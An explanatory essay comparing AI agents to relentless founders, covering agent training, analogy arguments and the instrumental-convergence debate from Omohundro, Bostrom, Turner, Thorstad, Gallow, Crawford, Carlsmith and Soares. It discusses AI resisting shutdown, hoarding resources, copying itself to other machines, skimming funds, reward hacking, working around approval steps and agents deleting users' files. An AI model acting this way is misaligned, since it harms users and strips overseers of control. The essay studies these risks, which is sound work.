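# Comparing AI Agents to Ambitious, Relentless People

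## What does it mean to compare an AI agent to an ambitious person?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little human direction between steps. Some agents now work on a single task for hours or days, and people who write about them often compare them to startup founders, empire builders or conquerors. The comparison is usually used to argue that because driven people push past obstacles and gather money, allies and influence while pursuing their goals, a capable enough agent will do the same, perhaps with fewer scruples. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how agents are made and what people mean when they call one "ambitious".

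### How a language model becomes an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text piece by piece. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected 211 crowdsourced definitions of "agent" and then, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on defining such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

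The model's abilities come from training in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. For text, this amounts to imitation learning, which means training a system to do what people did in the same situation. For example, a model that predicts well how an engineer's bug report continues can also write the rest of the report. Developers then tune the model on selected examples, which for agents increasingly include records of whole tasks. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), these records contain tool calls, intermediate checks and corrected failures, so that the model learns to "plan, act, verify, and recover". A model trained on many records in which an error leads to a second attempt will tend to make second attempts, and we can explain this tendency without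 assuming a drive behind it.

Next comes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Developers mostly scored chatbots on single replies, but they score agents on the whole run. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that an early action therefore gets credit or blame for everything that follows from it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the model as a "policy", a rule for picking the next action in a sequence, whereas earlier work treated it as a generator of single answers.

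*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives a simple version of the arithmetic behind training an agent. At each step the model writes a thought and chooses an action, and a tool returns an observation. This repeats until the model chooses to finish and gives an answer. The whole run is *y* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ), where each *a* is an action, each *o* is an observation and *t* is the last step. The run receives a reward *R*(*y*) that depends on whether the final answer matches the correct one. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of *R*(*y*) over many questions and runs.

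Because this formula does not score the route, a run that hits three dead ends and then finds the answer gets the same reward as one that goes straight there, while a run that gives up gets nothing. Training of this kind therefore favours persistence (continuing toward a goal after setbacks, by retrying or finding another route), even if no developer set out to reward it. The formula also does not measure whether the developers would have approved of the route, which leaves room for reward hacking, meaning scoring well by a route they did not intend. Developers can penalise particular routes, so the formula describes a pressure on the model rather than a settled outcome.

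How much each stage contributes is debatable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the competence of today's language models comes largely from imitation, whereas the competence of brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Both could be true if imitation produced most of the competence and reward produced the recent gains. The split matters for the comparison with people because an agent that learned persistence by imitating them may also have picked up their other habits, including scruples. If it persists because training rewarded persistence, it may lack the habits that usually accompany persistence in people.

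The rest of the agent is ordinary software. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this software the harness, the code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts, calls its tools, tracks the task's progress and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a shop's website rejects German postcodes. The model requests the relevant file and the harness fetches it. The model proposes a change, the harness runs the tests and returns an error, and the model reads the error and proposes something else. Without the loop, the model would have stopped after one answer. Some of an agent's apparent tenacity therefore comes from a few lines of code that call the model again.

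The postcode task also shows the difference between a final goal, which is pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which is pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Here the working checkout serves as the final goal. If the agent needs access to the customer database to repair the checkout, getting that access is an instrumental goal. Money is likewise an instrumental goal for a founder who raises it to build a product. Saying that an agent has goals need not imply that it feels any longing. Often it means only that the agent wants something in the behavioural sense, which is that it brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Much of the worry about agents rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and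 staying in operation.

### "Agentic" people

The word "agentic" encourages people to compare AI agents to ambitious people. According to Harmeet Kaur's CNN article *In the AI industry, ‘agentic’ takes on a life of its own*, the psychologist David Bakan used the word in 1966 for the self-assertive side of the psyche. It now describes software, and in Silicon Valley it is also praise for people who take initiative without waiting for permission. Interviewers for AI jobs reportedly ask candidates whether they are "agentic" or "mimetic", and they want people who are "agentic".

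A similar ideal existed before the word became fashionable. *Relentlessly Resourceful*, by the startup investor Paul Graham (2009), argues that the two words in its title are the best short description of a good founder. Graham thought relentlessness alone wasn't enough. Founders face new obstacles and can't know beforehand how hard each one will be to get past, so they have to keep trying new things. This is very close to persistence as defined above, and the log of an agent working through a string of failed tests does look like it.

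Yet "agency" has two distinct meanings, which Kaur illustrates with baseball. A free agent may sign with any willing team, while a player's agent negotiates for the player and according to the player's wishes. Under OpenAI's definition from October 2025, which Willison (2025) added to a collection of such definitions, AI agents are like the player's agent because they do work independently "on behalf of the user". Willison writes that people form their own goals and answer for what they do, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". His point about accountability is hard to dispute, since a performance review has no meaning for a program. His point about goals is less clear, since he left "set by a user" out of his own definition because one model can already set the goal for another.

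### How the argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy: a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is the driven person and the target is the AI agent. They are known to resemble each other in that both work toward a goal over a long time and look for another way when something blocks them. The further feature is whatever the speaker fears or hopes for, such as gathering power.

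The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, gives two conditions for such an argument. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. Counting resemblances does not work as a test, because some resemblances have no bearing on the conclusion.

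So the argument about AI agents depends on why ambitious people act as they do. Founders may gather money because it makes nearly every plan easier to carry out, and that reason applies to any system that makes plans and can spend. Or they may gather money because wealth gives them standing among their rivals. In that case, the argument doesn't extend to AI agents unless someone can show that such standing is useful to software.

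A disanalogy is a difference between two compared things that weakens an inference from one to the other. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction using an analogy to flowing fluid. Heat can't be poured into a cup, but that difference did no harm. Physicists then discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike the total amount of fluid, does not stay constant as it moves. The philosopher Mary Hesse judged that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable, because the constant total was central to the theory of fluid flow.

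What counts as central to a comparison depends on the inference being drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against Hesse's version of the test. For example, an AI agent's lack of a body is irrelevant to whether money would make its plans easier, but it matters a great deal to the argument that fear of prison will keep an agent honest, as it does some founders.

### Five parts of relentless ambition

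"Relentless ambition" is too broad a trait to apply to software by analogy with people. It combines at least five things, and evidence that an AI agent has one of them is not by itself evidence that it has the rest.

| Part | In a driven person | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Pitches to a fortieth investor after thirty-nine refusals | Rewrites a failing program again and again until it runs |
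| Resource acquisition | Raises capital and recruits allies | Gains money, computing power, access, allies or information that widen what it can do |
| Breadth of aim | Wants a restaurant in every city, where one good restaurant would satisfy somebody else | Pursues a goal with no natural finishing point |
| Disregard for rules | Opens without the licence | Works around a restriction in order to finish the task |
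| A motive of one's own | Would carry on unpaid and unasked | Pursues a goal that no user or developer gave it |

People can have some of these traits without the others. A tax inspector who spends two years on one company's accounts may be very persistent, trying a new line of inquiry whenever a document goes missing, but have almost none of the other traits. She follows every rule in the manual, wants nothing from the case beyond her salary, and drops it the day her superior closes the file. A hospital's fundraiser may bring in millions for purposes that other people chose. Graham himself thought that some mixture of resourcefulness, obedience and alliance-building works better in a big company than being relentlessly resourceful, and an employee who succeeds that way is both resourceful and obedient.

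A person can have a successful career without a motive of their own. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview about agency, Cate Hall says that until about the age of thirty she followed a path she had never decided she wanted. She followed it with excellence and endurance, through Yale Law School and work as a Supreme Court attorney. Conversely, she thinks someone may show great initiative in shaping a personal or spiritual life while caring little for money or professional success.

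Still, the five parts do seem to occur together in the people who come to mind first, which is much of why the comparison is appealing. Hall's interviewer had noticed that circles which prize ambition also contain many people with a dehumanising view of others. Hall guessed that this was a selection effect, in which some people look naturally "high-agency" because they never learned the usual social scripts, and the same people tend to be high in the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). This is a hunch from a conversation and should be treated as one. If it is right, persistence and ruthlessness occur together because both come from how certain people develop, not because persistence makes people ruthless.

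That would not by itself defeat the argument from founders to agents, because a strong correlation can support an analogy even when nobody knows the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, observed that points attract the fluid, and proposed an experiment to see whether they attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points. Hall's guess, however, does name a cause, a childhood without social scripts, and this has no obvious counterpart in training by reward. Imitation learning might produce the same combination of traits without that cause. A model trained on thousands of accounts of founders in which grit, greed and rule-breaking appear together might reproduce them together.

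### Predicting, explaining and warning

People also use the comparison for different purposes, some of which need more support than others. For example, someone might predict that an agent running a business will hoard cash because founders do. An experiment can refute that prediction, so making it requires the whole argument: a specific part of ambition, a reason to connect it to the features that agents and ambitious people share, and no difference between them that undermines the connection.

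Explaining behavior after the fact is much easier than predicting it, and therefore much less informative. Kaur likens agents to "a sort of bossy servant" after incidents in which agents with permission to tidy up their users' computers wiped out photo archives or marked whole inboxes for deletion. She also describes how the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup staffed entirely by AI agents. When the agents chatted about weekend hikes they had never taken, Ratliff joked that it sounded like a company retreat in the making. He later found more than a hundred messages planning one. Over-eager employees might behave like that, but so might a program that keeps a workplace conversation going in the expected style until something stops it. Since the story fits both explanations, it can't help us choose between them.

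A warning needs less support than a prediction. An analogy is often meant only to get an idea taken seriously. Darwin thought that the likeness to domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that this was enough to justify looking further. If the possible harm is large, slight support may also justify precautions. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes makes a strong prediction that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would "by default" be a "ruthless sociopath" unless somebody invents techniques to prevent it. This also compares the AI to an unusual kind of person. Byrnes has a fictional optimist object at once that the evidence from people and from today's language models points the other way, and Byrnes does not claim that most people, or most founders, are sociopaths. The analogy therefore cannot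 establish the prediction, which needs support from an account of how such a system would choose its actions.

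## Why would so many goals lead an agent to gather resources and power?

The best-known explanation of why an AI agent would gather money, tools and influence is based on planning rather than human nature. An agent that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal will often do best to get something useful first, and money and computing power are useful for almost anything. If this reasoning holds, it identifies a cause of resource acquisition that works the same way in people and in software, which the comparison with founders does not. Hardly anyone disputes that resources help with most goals, but people disagree about whether an agent would therefore pursue them, how much it would want, and whether it would take them from somebody else.

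### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless somebody counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute summary, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

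Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. It would play better with more computing power, so it will try to get more. Nothing in its goal concerns other people, so it has no reason to care whom it hurts. Omohundro concludes that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". If engineers forbid the robot to alter its own code, he expects it to keep looking for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a second machine to run the altered code.

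Real systems have to weigh several aims against each other, which Omohundro explains using economics. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much of each to play. Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never be better off. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that rivals currently exploit, but Omohundro thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would find and remove all of them in advance. Its behavior would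 then be close to what Omohundro calls "rational economic behavior".

This argument relies on the economic picture in two places. The first is the assumption that an AI system would make the effort to become consistent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who otherwise accepts much of the argument, points out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding incoherent beliefs and saves some effort. The second is the content of the utility function. The theorem requires only that preferences be consistent, whatever they are, so an agent that consistently prefers a quiet afternoon to owning a bank satisfies it. The chess robot is dangerous because Omohundro gave it a utility function in which only chess counts, so harming people does not lower its utility.

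### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis is meant to show that we can still predict some of what such a machine would do without knowing its final goal. Some things would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

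Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, since not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of their other goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. If Bostrom is right, an agent that gathers resources may be less like an ambitious conqueror than like a person filing taxes, who does it because it helps with other goals.

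Bostrom also notes that people often accumulate wealth for social reasons, to gain status, mates, friends and influence. He argues that an AI without these motives would still have reason to keep accumulating resources, because a technologically advanced agent could always use more of them, for example for backup copies, defences or computers for working out better plans. Even a very limited goal might not stop it. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to count them again and again. Each check would add less certainty, but the agent would carry on as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. It is debatable whether the thousandth recount serves the goal, and Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

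Bostrom attaches a condition to the paperclip example, saying that the agent could pursue resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost" to doing so. He adds that agents without easy ways of getting resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that competition from similarly powerful agents complicates things in ways that nobody fully understands. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he nonetheless reached the much larger conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Gallow criticizes that phrase in *Instrumental Divergence* but notes that Bostrom hedges most of his claims.

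### Power as a range of options

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in words, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) attempted a formal proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether agents without any human-like instinct for power would still seek it, since several prominent researchers had dismissed the worry as a projection of human psychology onto machines.

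Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of a world made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function *R* that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as follows:

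POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy collects starting from *s*. The agent can't change the reward for the state it already occupies, so the formula subtracts that reward, *R*(*s*). The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E stands for an average over many reward functions. Power is therefore how well an agent could do from *s*, on average, across many possible goals.

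Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. The right path leads to a hub, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. Each of the four outcomes has a value drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a uniform one between 0 and 1. A patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it goes right whenever B, C or D has the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so the agent goes right three times in four.

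The power of A is the average of one draw, 1/2, and the power of the hub is the average of the best of three draws, 3/4. The hub's power matches the three-in-four chance only because the draws are uniform. Another distribution would change the power but not the chance. The preference for the hub also depends heavily on patience. An agent with γ at 0 looks one step ahead and compares the value of A with the value of standing at the hub. If those values also come from one distribution, it goes each way equally often.

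Drawing values at random simplifies the argument, but the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require it. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the highest value is somewhere beyond the hub, and in 6 it is at A. More generally, if one choice offers a copy of every option the other offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the first choice as favour the second, provided the layout of the world meets certain conditions.

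Shutdown is much like outcome A, because it is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, one wrong turn leads to a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of possible futures open. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, a perfectly patient optimal player avoids the ghost, even if the reward has nothing to do with the game's score and nobody has given the player a fear of death.

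The proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and the paper acknowledges that trained systems are rarely optimal. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents." It gives no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in the paper's sense would take power away from others.

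### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks most of the argument lies in the gap between the proofs and the conjecture. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

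Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some degree, far fewer rob banks for it, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. Anyone who argues that an AI agent would take over because power is useful has to explain why it would pursue power so much further than nearly all people do.

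He has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems for this purpose. One is that they concern resistance to shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent is already pursuing something terrible. Resistance explains why people couldn't simply turn the agent off, but not why it would pursue something terrible. Power in the formal sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense, since an agent may be putting itself in the best position to save the whales.

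Another objection is about counting outcomes. Suppose that A in the earlier fork is shutdown, and that developers replace it with nine harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Thorstad's example is an agent counting sheep in a place called Dreamland. Nine of the twelve final outcomes are now on the left, so by the same arithmetic a patient agent would go left three times in four. If that is right, developers can easily remove the danger. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what an agent would do about shutdown.

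This objection seriously weakens arguments that rest on counts alone. The three-in-four figure assumed that the values were drawn independently. If B, C and D are all worth the same to the agent, the hub is the better choice only half the time. The objection applies less to money than to Dreamland, because the things money can buy differ in ways that matter to almost any planner. Money is worth having because of these differences, not because of the number of things it can buy.

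The remaining objection is that no actual agent has the reshuffled values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way, and listing more crimes he could commit wouldn't make it any likelier. An agent's behaviour depends on the values its training actually produced. Turner and colleagues had partly granted this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

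So much depends on how well training instils values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He gave the language model GPT-4o a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it did not take the instruction absurdly literally, as older, simpler systems might have. But it is weak evidence about how an agent would act hours into a task, under training that rewarded finishing, because a model could recognise that an act is wrong when asked about it and still do it.

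### What if the goals really were random?

Thorstad objects that trained values aren't random. Gallow, also a philosopher, assumes for the sake of argument that they are, and asks how much follows from that. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices would be rational given those desires.

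Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. He also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is always useful. But so are birthday candles that one can have without giving anything up, and nobody predicts that robots will acquire those.

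Gallow proves that, in a one-off decision, an agent with random desires is just as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk. This result is less damaging to Bostrom's argument than it sounds. People raise money to use it later, so we shouldn't expect an agent to acquire resources when it has no later decisions to make.

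Gallow does find some biases. Even in a one-off decision, if there are three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. When decisions come in sequence, she also tends to preserve her current desires and to favour choices that leave her more options later. He illustrates this last tendency with a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. She will probably wait on the first day, because one prize is unlikely to beat all the later ones. The game has the same structure as the fork, but with more outcomes beyond the hub.

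However, having more choices later doesn't necessarily mean having more safety or resources. Gallow changes the game so that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends it, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. A bias toward options that leave more choices for later makes her more likely to pull the trigger. He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Somebody asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Removing humanity might also reduce the number of choices Sia faces, since agents tend to force decisions on one another.

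Gallow considers preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent which abandons a goal commits no failure of means-end rationality, because by the time the old goal goes unserved, the agent no longer has it. As for resources, random goals give an agent some reason to keep its options open, but how often that means gathering money or power depends on the decisions it faces.

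### What another round of funding is worth

The three-in-four figure also holds only if reaching the hub carries no penalty. Suppose that going there subtracts *c* from the value of the outcome, which is measured from 0 to 1. The agent then goes right only if the best of three draws beats the single draw by more than *c*, which has probability 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. When *c* is 0.25, this probability is almost exactly one half, so the preference for the hub disappears.

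Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, is sceptical largely because of drawbacks like this. Crawford (2023) agrees that nobody can fetch the coffee if they are dead, but denies that every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include personal security. He considers a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed, and which uses up one more star to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. He argues that this is a very poor investment, which only extreme pressure to optimise would make worthwhile, and that companies have no commercial reason to build systems that ignore returns on investment.

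Crawford also considers a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek over tens of millions of games. The hiders eventually learned to lock away all the movable objects at the start, and some readers saw this as early evidence of resource acquisition. But the hiders took control of objects only when doing so began to help them win. They left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them to climb over walls. Crawford acknowledges that a more intelligent agent might have seen the need many steps ahead.

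The cost of raising money gives a founder a reason to stop raising it. Suppose her aim is worth 100 to her, and her chance of success is 20% if she works alone, 50% after one round of funding and 55% after two. The value of each plan is her chance of success times 100, minus the cost of the rounds.

| Funding rounds | Chance of success | Aim worth 100, each round costs 10 | Aim worth 100, each round costs 2 | Aim worth 1,000, each round costs 10 |
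|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| One | 50% | 40 | 48 | 490 |
| Two | 55% | 35 | 51 | 530 |

If each round of funding costs a founder 10, she stops after one, because a second would add only 5 to the expected value of her aim. If each round costs 2, the second is worth raising. A larger aim has the same effect as cheaper funding because it also lowers the cost of a round relative to what is at stake. This is one reason to distinguish breadth of aim from persistence. If two founders are equally stubborn and equally clever about money, the one who wants a restaurant in every city will still raise more of it.

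A founder spends months on a funding round, gives up part of the company and takes on investors who can refuse her things. An AI agent with permission to rent servers may need only a single command and the rental fee. If the agent gives up less for each gain, it will keep gathering resources after a founder with the same aim and prospects has stopped. As what it gives up approaches zero, it will stop only when gathering more would add nothing. Bostrom's paperclip maker never reaches that point, because it can always become slightly more certain of meeting its goal. Crawford and Bostrom therefore largely agree about the logic, but they disagree about how easy resources will be to get and whether anyone will build an agent that pursues such small gains.

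Greater intelligence does not lower every cost, though. Gallow observes that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so an agent's costs depend partly on its desires. A machine that loves calculating the digits of π may count every minute spent acquiring computers as a minute lost. Developers can also add costs. If each new server requires a person's approval, and the agent dislikes the delay as much as the founder dislikes a funding round, it will stop where she does. If it could easily get around the approval, it would keep going past that point, unless it also counted evasion as a cost.

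### When a grab for power would be rational

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed earlier versions of the argument that AI might seek power over people. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says some of his previous work left instrumental convergence too vague. Having *some* reason to seek power is not enough to make it rational for an AI to "go rogue" (roughly, to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended), so he sets out the conditions that must hold first.

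His conditions on agency are that the AI can search over plans and choose between them, that this planning drives its behaviour, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that the plans it considers include rogue ones. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan for a robbery without any of its own behaviour coming from a plan.

At least some of the agent's goals must also concern results in the world, over a period long enough both to gain power and to use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power helpful but have no time to break into anyone's servers, whereas an agent told to help a company grow over five years has plenty of time. The long-horizon tasks that prompt the comparison with founders are also the most likely to meet this condition. Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet many of the conditions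 on agency and goals, and that companies are aiming for the rest because they want AI systems that can run projects.

He is much less sure about incentives. An AI has to compare its best rogue plan with its best ordinary one. A simplified version of Carlsmith's scheme is that going rogue is rational when

*p*(*G* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that the rogue plan works, *G* is how much the agent values what it would gain, *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, *F* is how much it dislikes failing, and *S* is how well the ordinary plan satisfies it. Carlsmith illustrates the scheme with an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million. She would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name, and she has an even chance of failing or getting caught. Whether she tries depends partly on how much she likes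 her job.

For the founder, raising one honest round is worth 40 after subtracting its cost of 10, so *S* is 40. She could instead forge her accounts, which would be worth 100 to her if it worked and leave her 60 worse off if she were exposed. If she has no scruples and a 50% chance of success, the fraud is worth only 20. If the chance rises to 90%, the fraud is worth 84 and she commits it. When success is nearly certain, almost nothing except scruples would deter her. If they took 50 off the value of success, the fraud would be worth 39 at the same 90% chance, just below the honest round.

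According to Carlsmith, the older arguments tended to assume a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an agent needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route that its scruples don't rule out, so even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to motivate it. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that an AI could gain such an advantage if progress were very fast. For weaker agents, we can conclude very little from the usefulness of power until we also know how likely they are to succeed, how bad failure would be for them, what their scruples rule out, and how strongly they want the outcome.

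### Power for its own sake

All of this assumes that an agent seeks power because it has worked out that power would help. Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author, has since made a separate argument that doesn't require this calculation. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining power, such as money, access or computing time. Training will therefore repeatedly reward the systems for actions that gain power. Turner suggests this may strengthen a tendency to gain power for the AI's own sake as well as for the user's task.

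Turner gives invented examples. In a mild case, an agent reserves a little more computing time than it needs, "just in case", or skims a small sum into its own account while making money for a user. In a serious case, it copies itself to another set of machines and explains that this will help it serve the user better. The agent may have no grand plan and may even care about people. Turner compares this behavior with flattery in chatbots, which he thinks arises because training rewards answers that please human raters.

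If Turner is right, the founder's arithmetic offers less protection, because an agent that values resources for themselves gains from the second funding round even when it doesn't help with the task. The argument is weakest where it infers a motive from rewarded actions. An agent that needs a server to finish a job and an agent that likes having servers will both rent one, and both get the same reward for finishing the job. Training might just as well produce the habit of getting what a task needs and then giving it up. Since resources take time and money to acquire, developers who penalise waste would also discourage hoarding.

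The argument does at least lead to predictions. Turner expects that agents will be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals, and that they will seek it in situations unlike their training, without any apparent larger plan. An agent that kept renting servers after its task ended would be evidence for his view, while routinely giving them back would be evidence against it.

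## Does success at long, hard tasks require wanting something?

The arguments about power assume an agent that already has a goal and plans how to reach it. In 2023 the best-known AI systems were chatbots, which answered a question and then stopped, and some people asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven agents would admit their mistake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that chatbots seemed to want nothing for the same reason that they couldn't run a large engineering project. If he was right, an AI that can run such a project will also act as if it wants the project to succeed.

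### Reorienting after surprises

A long-horizon task requires many dependent steps over hours, days or longer. Soares observes that plans for such tasks keep running into "wrenches", or unexpected obstacles. Suppose a founder plans to open a bakery in June, but the landlord sells the building, the flour supplier goes bankrupt and an inspector demands another sink. The bakery will open only if she keeps finding other ways to open it, instead of turning to a new project after each surprise.

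An observer could describe all this without knowing how she feels about bread. Soares means wanting in this behavioural sense, and makes no claim about what an AI that behaves this way might feel. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, since it tends to reach it however its opponent moves.

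Soares had argued elsewhere that, in a complicated world, a system could not replace wanting with a complete plan written in advance, because the plan would have to cover every surprise. If a month-long project meets one surprise a day, and each can turn out in four ways, a complete plan has 4³⁰ branches, or about a billion billion. It is far easier to keep a planner running and let it respond to what happens.

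Another way to finish a long task is to make very few mistakes. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) models long tasks as sequences of steps. In the simplest model, every step has the same probability *p* of success, so the chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 90% right completes it about once in 38,000 attempts. But if the second agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing also rises to 37%.

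The ability to recover from setbacks can therefore make up for many mistakes. But avoiding mistakes isn't always enough, because some setbacks, like the landlord's decision to sell, aren't the founder's doing. So Soares's argument is strongest for tasks like building a company and weaker for a long calculation, where nothing unexpected arrives from outside.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that although an AI that succeeds at long tasks must pursue some target, it needn't be the one its developers trained it on. Human evolution favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced people who want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led to descendants fairly reliably until people invented birth control, which made it clear that they had never been aiming at descendants as such. An AI might likewise pursue things that merely went along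 with success in training. If it had also become very good at getting past obstacles, Soares expects that it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another one.

### The employee's goals and the manager's

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a system can be good at working out how to achieve X without wanting X in any sense that makes it dangerous. If someone asks it about Y tomorrow, it may apply the same skill to Y. Language models in 2023 could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, and a new prompt gave them a new goal. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it shifted from the harmless meaning of "want" to the dangerous one.

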